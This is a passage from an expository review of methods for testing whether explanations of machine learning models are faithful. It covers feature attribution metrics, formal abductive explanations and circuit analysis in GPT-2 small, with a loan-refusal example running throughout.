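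The best attribution on this measure depends on which changes the evaluator makes. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is best when the evaluator makes very small changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which credits each feature with the drop in output caused by removing it, is best when the evaluator sets single features to zero. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of groups of features.

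The loan example shows the same dependence. Replacing one fact counts as a change of 1. If the bank replaces one fact at a time, the values 0.1 for default, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt predict every drop perfectly, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.036. If the bank replaces all three at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 1.0, while the one-at-a-time values predict 0.8 and have an infidelity of 0.04. A developer who can choose the changes can therefore make either attribution score better.

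Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, so low sensitivity alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of nearby inputs, lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. Too much smoothing would hide real differences, because a small change in income near the bank's threshold, for example, can alter which facts matter to the decision.

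### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, which have thousands of features, evaluators usually test the whole ranking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests for this. In the deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and plots the model's score for the original class. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the evaluator starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so the area is large.

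The two tests also disagree about the loan. If the bank deletes the facts in the Shapley order (default, income, debt), the score falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.5. If it deletes income first, then default and debt, the score falls to 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the area is 0.4, which is better. On insertion, the Shapley order does better, with an area of 0.6 against 0.43 for the income-first order. Deletion favours income because removing it from the full set lowers the score most, while insertion favours default because it raises the score most when added on its own.

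With images, the shape of a heatmap also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to maps that spread importance more widely. It recommends deletion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an image unlike the model's usual inputs.

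As with ERASER, the areas are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, a study of models that classify heart rhythms, uses a random ranking as its baseline. Removing the 20% of each recording that the explanation ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for the random ranking. The insertion area was 0.89 for the explanation's ranking and 0.51 for the random one. These results show that the explanation's ranking contains information about the model, but not that it is the best available or good enough for a doctor to use.

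### Why reasonable measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of these conflicts. They write a faithfulness measure as

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr],$$

where $e$ is the explanation. They call this the faithfulness functional. It has three parts, and a choice of all three is a specification, $\Sigma$. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the evaluator compares with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines what counts as a favourable response from the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes five of those and the deletion curve, which they treat in the same way.

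| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score drops | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | Score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of a fixed size replaced | Larger drops for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
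| Deletion curve | Features removed in ranked order | Score is low early | Weighted average |
| Insertion curve | Features restored in ranked order | Score is high early | Weighted average |

In the loan example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the first two columns. Such conflicts can arise even when the model isn't erratic. In the proof that common measures can reverse each other's rankings, as in the loan table, the model's score never falls when one more feature is set to the applicant's value.

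Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. Everyone who uses these measures wants the explanation's claim about the model to be correct, but a bare rationale does not settle what that claim is. "Default" could mean that the default was nearly enough to produce the refusal, or that the refusal depended on it. An attribution could be a prediction about the effect of each change, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features. The explanation's purpose has to determine which claim is meant. For example, a bank that writes legal notices of refusal has to decide what it is telling applicants when it names a reason.

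One of the two alternatives to this view fails for the main conflicts. This is the idea that the measures are imperfect instruments for the same quantity, like thermometers with different errors, so better measurement should bring them together. The loan table contains no measurement error, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree there because they are different quantities. The alternative may still apply to some details, such as two ways of approximating the same set of altered inputs.

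The other possibility is that people have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. One person might require the model's internal computation to use the named features, while another cares only about what happens when someone removes them. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share a standard, because each checks a claim against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This reply is weaker than the first, because the shared standard is partly a result of their choice to include only measures that use those scores. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, where it is persuasive, but it does not settle whether someone who asks about a model's internal workings has the same concept in mind.

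### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A model's response to an altered input is good evidence only if the alteration does what the evaluator intends. Removing part of an image leaves a black or grey patch, which the model may never have seen in training. Its confidence may then fall because the patch is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, point out that an explanation method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal creates the most disruptive artefacts. Correlated features cause the opposite problem. Removing an important feature may have little effect if the model can get the same information from one that remains, and a good explanation will then score badly.

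*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every example in the dataset, trains new models on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new models are trained on altered examples, the altered test examples are no longer unfamiliar to them. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each explanation method and each level of removal. In a check on artificial data, they removed the uninformative features first, and accuracy after retraining held steady until removal reached the informative features, at 75% of the total.

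*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, new models kept the original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. This does not necessarily mean that the methods had picked unimportant pixels.

But ROAR tests retrained models, not the model that needed explaining. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, the result indicates how well a method finds key features in the dataset. Suppose the bank's model relies on past defaults and never receives postcodes. The bank deletes the default field, adds the postcode, and retrains. If the new model does as well as the old one, the bank has learned that postcodes can stand in for defaults, but not why the original model refused this applicant. The ROAR paper acknowledges a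 related weakness: if several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

Changes unrelated to the model can also raise ROAR scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data. Such operations cannot add information about the model, but they often improved the scores. The improvement was associated with blurriness on all three image datasets they tried, and also in ROAD, a later variant that avoids retraining. This is consistent with the 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10, in which smoothing one method's maps raised its score to the level of the best methods. A high ROAR score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the evaluator compares maps of similar smoothness.

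For a loan model with a few inputs, choosing realistic replacement values is usually better than retraining the model. These values can come from the approved reference applicant, but the bank should still check that each mixed application describes someone who could exist.

### Random weights and known answers

Another way to test an explanation method is to change the model and keep the input the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. A method that explains the model should give a different map when the weights change. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

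This study found that some heatmaps look much the same for trained and untrained networks. The methods that failed included guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a companion test in which the evaluator shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a second model on them. Shuffling breaks the real relationship between inputs and labels, so the second model's maps should differ from the original model's.

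*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result of the check depends on the data. It used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct region was known for each. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object for both networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A failure on one dataset may therefore partly reflect features of the images, such as strong edges, to which trained and random networks both respond. But the two-object test is coarse, because a method could highlight the right object without identifying which parts of it mattered.

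Tests with a known answer let the evaluator count errors directly. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which high fidelity to a model's predictions did not reliably indicate that an explanation was correct. Rule-based methods missed some features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Attribution methods overlooked relevant features and gave others the wrong weight.

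The known answer in such a test must describe the model, not just the data. An evaluator who generates data from a formula knows what determines the labels, but a network trained on that data may have learned a shortcut instead. It is safer to write the model's formula by hand, or to confirm separately that the trained network uses the intended features. A method that passes may still fail on a larger model, so these tests identify bad methods more reliably than good ones.

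### Twelve methods on heart recordings

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to the same models. They used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. For each of nine diagnostic classes, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared 12 attribution methods. The networks were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every class. AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

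The methods often produced different heatmaps for the same network and recording. Closely related methods could give nearly identical heatmaps, with a correlation of up to 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. Even if none of the methods is wrong, the heatmap a doctor sees would depend on which one the software's developer chose.

Arends and colleagues then replaced the 30% of data points that each method ranked highest, using values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise. AUROC fell to about 0.50 with the ranking from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 for most methods, but only to 0.92 with GradCAM, which locates important regions from the activity of a late layer. The researchers replaced the same amount of data for every method, so the amount of noise cannot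 explain the gap. The pattern of replacement might explain some of it, because replacing scattered points distorts a heartbeat differently from replacing one continuous stretch.

SmoothGrad also gave the most consistent maps across the ten networks for each class, with a mean correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers randomised the weights of a network that detects atrial fibrillation, SmoothGrad was one of three methods whose maps were still somewhat correlated with the originals. SmoothGrad therefore did best on two tests but fell short on a third, so relying on any one of them would have been misleading. The three results can all hold, because SmoothGrad may find points that matter to the trained network while also responding to the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for a random network.

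The results on consistency are harder to interpret. Average correlation across networks was only 0.52, which Arends and colleagues treat as a sign of unreliability, citing the principle that models which compute the same function should get the same explanation. But ten networks with similar accuracy do not necessarily compute the same function, and Arends and colleagues also suggest that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid representations. If two networks rely on different parts of the heartbeat, a faithful method should give different maps.

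*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this conflict as a theorem, with a proof checked by the software Lean. Suppose that income and debt are closely correlated among borrowers, and that two training runs produce equally accurate models, one of which relies more on income and the other more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A method can satisfy both requirements only by leaving the two features unranked, so no method can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. A scientist who wants to learn about heart disease from many models may reasonably give up some faithfulness to any one of them, but the refused applicant should not, because only one model scored her application.

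### What attributions cannot reveal

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can fail to answer them better than chance. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Its members satisfy two conditions:

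- The attributions are complete, which here means that they add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- They are linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Suppose a user wants to know from an attribution which of two ways the model behaves near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Call the chance of correctly accepting one possibility the specificity, and the chance of correctly detecting the other the sensitivity, each in the worst case over the models in question. The theorem states that

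$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. This is because these attributions also depend on how the model scores baseline applicants far from this one. Suppose that near the applicant, one model's refusal score falls with income and another's rises. One can adjust both models elsewhere until income gets the same attribution in each. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this, such as neural networks, so it does not apply to linear models.

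A worst-case result might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model near the input. On images, every method was close to chance.

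This is compatible with the LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which resetting features to their average in the order given by SHAP's interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk quickly. Resetting features to the average is the kind of comparison with a baseline that SHAP summarises, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes around the actual input. SHAP values can therefore be accurate about the difference between an applicant and a typical borrower and still mislead her about what a modest pay rise would do.

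They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the evaluator samples values in that range and runs the model on each. If the output can change only at a limited rate, the evaluator can calculate how many runs give a chosen level of confidence. In their example, with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but a bank with a specific question about one applicant's income can answer it this way with little computation.

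### Explanations with proofs

Sampling can miss a rare exception. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and other researchers in formal explainability aim to rule exceptions out. They translate a classifier into logical constraints and use an automated reasoner to prove statements about it. Their central notion is the abductive explanation, a set of features $R$ that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take:

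$$\forall x' : \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in R} x'_i = x_i\Bigr) \rightarrow f(x') = f(x).$$

The set must also be minimal, so that leaving out any feature breaks the guarantee.

Suppose each fact in the loan example can take only the refused applicant's value or the reference applicant's. The refusal then has two abductive explanations, "default and income" and "income and debt". The letter that cites default and debt does not give an abductive explanation, because an applicant with those two facts and the reference applicant's income gets the loan. Contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of facts whose change could reverse the decision. Here they are "income" and "default and debt". Every abductive explanation shares at least one fact with every contrastive one.

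Income appears in both abductive explanations, although its Shapley value is lower than that of the default. Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva built small classifiers with a more extreme mismatch, where a feature that appears in no abductive explanation has a larger Shapley value than a feature that appears in at least one. They regard this as a defect of Shapley values. A defender could answer that Shapley values were designed to divide up a difference in scores, not to show whether a feature can affect the decision. Either way, a bank should not use the size of a Shapley value as proof that a fact was needed for the refusal.

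The guarantee has limits too. It covers every combination of values that the constraints allow, including applicants who could not exist, and the model's odd behaviour on such cases can force extra features into the explanation. Adding constraints can exclude these applicants, but the proof then depends on those constraints being correct. The guarantee also covers only the decision, not how close the score was to the threshold. Finally, one decision may have many abductive explanations, and the logic does not determine which one the applicant should receive.

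The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A simple procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, using the reasoner to check at each step whether the decision could now change. Each check is easy for a single decision tree. For a neural network, the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size in the worst case, so researchers have mostly used exact methods on tree-based models and small networks. Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee, for instance that the decision stays the same for 95% of inputs. They must then choose which inputs to count, which brings back the disagreement about comparisons that proofs had seemed to avoid.

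## How can an explanation of a model's internal workings be checked?

Shapley values and abductive explanations describe how a model's output depends on its input, but not how the model calculates that output. A developer who wants to know how the bank's network combines default and debt must therefore examine its internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by changing a network's internal activity while it runs and measuring the effect on its output. Their most developed technique is the search for circuits.

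### Finding a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied how the model does indirect object identification, which means continuing a text like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They measured this behaviour by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

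GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, parts that move information from one word's position to another's. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output:

1. They wrote a contrasting version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice and no single answer was right.
2. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent to the output with what it sent on the contrasting sentence. This is a form of patching. A large change in the logit difference meant that the head mattered.
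3. They repeated the test to find the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input.
4. They examined what each head attended to and copied, to work out its role.
5. They ablated every head outside the proposed circuit and measured how well the remaining heads did the task.

The ablation replaced each head's activity with its average over the contrasting sentences. Setting the activity to zero is simpler, but later parts of the network may depend on a normal level, and zeros gave noisy results.

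The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer later heads away from "John", and some copy the remaining name to the output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit with a set of heads $K$ ablated.

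- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ within the circuit.
- Minimality requires every head to matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

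For a circuit, faithfulness measures only whether the named parts can reproduce the behaviour being explained. This is narrower than its meaning for explanations in general, and resembles the sufficiency of a rationale. A circuit could pass this test and still omit much of what the full model does.

In GPT-2 small, for example, when researchers ablated all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied it instead. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them had a smaller faithfulness gap than the full circuit (0.1 versus 0.46), but did clearly worse on completeness when the researchers ablated random sets or whole groups of heads. Ranking the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete one.

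Even the full circuit failed the hardest completeness test, although it did well with random sets and whole groups. A search for the worst set $K$ found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore captures much of the behaviour but does not account for everything the model can use to produce it.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on which connections the evaluator leaves intact. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any part that belongs to the circuit, while stricter ones keep only the connections in the circuit itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the looser method could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report which method they used.

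### Causal abstraction

A list of attention heads does not explain what each one computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the steps inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of the network's details. It also expresses patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in the theory's terms.

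Suppose someone proposes that the bank's network follows a simple algorithm: it computes whether an applicant's debt is too high for her income, then refuses her if it is or if she has ever defaulted. To test this, a researcher takes two applicants who have never defaulted, one with too much debt and one without. She runs the network on the first applicant, but replaces the activity that supposedly represents whether debt is too high with the corresponding activity from the second applicant's run. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network should now approve the loan. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

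This tests more than the final decision, because the algorithm must also predict what happens when its intermediate steps change. Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers look for an approximate match, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls approximate causal abstraction.

The researcher must also decide which internal activity represents "debt too high". The rule that links the algorithm's steps to the network's activity is called an alignment map. Most studies allow only linear maps, although the theory does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, an alignment map can link any network to any algorithm. A complex enough map can rearrange the network's activity to fit the algorithm, whatever the network was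 doing. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John, which those models cannot do.

High accuracy is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the map is simple. The maps needed for perfect accuracy became less complex as the models trained, which suggests that a map's complexity is informative. But researchers have not agreed on how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial results, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways.

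### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many tests and did not correct for chance results. Interpretability methods can also find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing. The paper separates four kinds of failure:

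- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample of inputs, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly. A two-step algorithm may be too simple for the bank's network, for example.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
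- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researchers measure one thing and report another. For example, they show that they can read a concept from the network's activity, and conclude that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error. For many mismatches, the paper recommends a control: run the same analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied this idea to heatmaps, and the newer paper turns it into a significance test for any method that gives a score. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $T$ is the score, then

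$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \geq T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a modest number can give a significant result.

The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks. Random layers can do well because they pass on information about which words are in the text, which is often enough for a probe to get the answer. A probe that beats chance may therefore be using only information that was already in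 the network's input.

The choice of control also matters. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The randomised models used as controls kept the trained model's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before further processing. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's final layers did better than random layers on top of the same embeddings, so the later layers added something. Randomising the embeddings too would instead have tested whether training had added anything at all.

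The paper calls this control a low bar. The control can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits.

### Why redundancy produces rival explanations

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four problems, and redundancy is its main source for methods that ablate or swap parts. If a network has several routes that can each produce the same behaviour, a circuit containing any one of them will reproduce it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of this redundancy.

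The paper gives a minimal case, which also works for the loan. Suppose two units, A and B, each take the value 1 if the applicant has defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the network refuses the loan if either unit is 1. Ablating a unit sets it to 0. Three circuits reproduce every normal decision, but they differ when a researcher forces one unit to 1 for an applicant who has never defaulted:

| Explanation | Normal decisions | Force A to 1 | Force B to 1 |
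|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | Refuse | Refuse |
| Circuit with A only | All correct | Refuse | Approve |
| Circuit with B only | All correct | Approve | Refuse |
| Circuit with A and B | All correct | Refuse | Refuse |

The usual faithfulness test cannot distinguish the three circuits. Preferring small circuits rules out the only one that describes the whole network and leaves A and B. These two are mirror images, so other explanatory virtues cannot distinguish them either. Forcing single units to 1 does identify the right circuit, so more varied interventions can identify the right explanation when a preference for simplicity does not. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

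A network can have many rival explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read consistently as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network. Both fitted, with a total of 159 mappings that had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. None of the other small networks they tested had exactly one circuit interpretation.

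XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations, so a richer task might leave fewer valid ones. The results partly support this, since networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, up to four gates. But larger networks had more, and the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results show that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual criteria without being the only one that does, though they don't establish how many explanations fit a modern language model.

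### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers can repeat a search for circuits in a language model and compare the results, even though they can't list every circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap as the number of connections (edges) that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 56% when they resampled the same data 100 times and about 80% when they paraphrased the prompts. Changing the method could reduce the overlap further. Two reasonable settings for the same Llama model and task gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three.

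They point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because some of it may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 80%.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much such differences change what an analyst would report, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. The study varied the method of scoring edges, the type of ablation, the contrasting sentences, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each gave a circuit.

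A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement described the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the settings, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. The table shows how often two settings produced different statements.

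| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All settings | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Statement about layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The metric made more difference than any other single setting, but most pairs of circuits still disagreed when it was held constant. The median pair shared only 4% of their edges.

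Circuit size explains much of this. The threshold rule produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of all pairs consisted of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Mahale regards the two most common statements as contradictory, but both could be true if the few strongest edges are in late layers and most of the weaker ones are in early layers. Reporting each circuit's size along with its location would remove some of the apparent conflict.

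At equal size, the circuits were on average more stable than random ones (27.5% disagreement against 42.3%), so the search does find something about the model. This held for circuits of up to 200 edges, but those of 500 to 2,000 edges were less stable than random ones, partly because large random circuits touch nearly every part of the network and so almost always give the same statement. Even with size fixed and only layers reported, the disagreement rate was 27.1%, above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

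The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. The study is good evidence that an analyst should not report one circuit, found with one group of settings, as the explanation of this behaviour, but it cannot show how often the same problem would arise elsewhere.

### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different edges may still describe the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words in some sequences and rarer words in others. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, which could suggest that the models process the two differently.

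Further tests suggested a single mechanism across the groups of words. Edges that appeared only in circuits for one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between runs on common and rare words also didn't disrupt the computation. Small differences in the data seem to determine which redundant edges the search selects.

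A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the network. Their method detected the difference. This complements the random-weight control, which checks for false positives.

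Mahale argues that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of examples, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015. But accuracy ranged from 51% for some circuit sizes to 95% for others, so many of these circuits did the task badly. Two poor circuits that fail on different examples do not show that the model has two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues had chosen their thresholds to balance size against accuracy, and in all but the smallest model their circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The two studies are compatible because good circuits found by one method can be different samples of one mechanism, while a wide range of settings also produces inaccurate circuits.

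Published explanations can appear to conflict for a similar reason. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a third study re-examined the rival mechanisms from Chughtai and colleagues and from Stander and colleagues, and found both accounts partly correct but not directly comparable because their methods differed. They propose a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results after publication, since these now tend to get lost in forum posts and private messages.

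### Matching claims to evidence

Two further proposals from 2026 concern how researchers word their claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise theirs as "Validation is not identification." They mean that a good score for a circuit does not establish that the circuit is the cause of the behaviour, because that conclusion also depends on assumptions the score does not test. They want any paper with a causal claim to:

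- say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the assumptions would be that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching does not activate routes the model normally leaves unused, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The second assumption is a concern because Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can change an output through a route other than the one under study.

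Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Eight used a score wholly or partly in place of them. Two people then coded 30 more papers for the study and also found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, so this adds little evidence about what the papers contain. Papers without this section may still test their assumptions. Wang and colleagues never listed completeness as an assumption, but they tested it and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The proposal's main benefit would be to make such results easier to find.

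Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, match the wording of a claim to its evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. They use the example of a language model that declines harmful requests:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activity predicts whether the model declines | One can read the decision from this layer | This layer makes the decision |
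| Changing the activity changes how often the model declines | Intervening here affects the behaviour on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism for declining |
| For one prompt, a change would have made the model decline | The change would have worked for this prompt | The change would work for other prompts |

They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a specific change to a specific prompt, because a researcher can make the change and run the prompt again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard note that the effect of one component can be computed exactly once the input and the replacement are fixed. It is much harder to show that the changed activity represents a particular concept, or that the result holds for other prompts.

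By this standard, ablation results for the Mary and John circuit support the claim that these heads affect the answer on the kind of sentences tested, but not the claim that the circuit is the only mechanism. The backup heads are direct evidence against the second claim.

### Is there a single true explanation?

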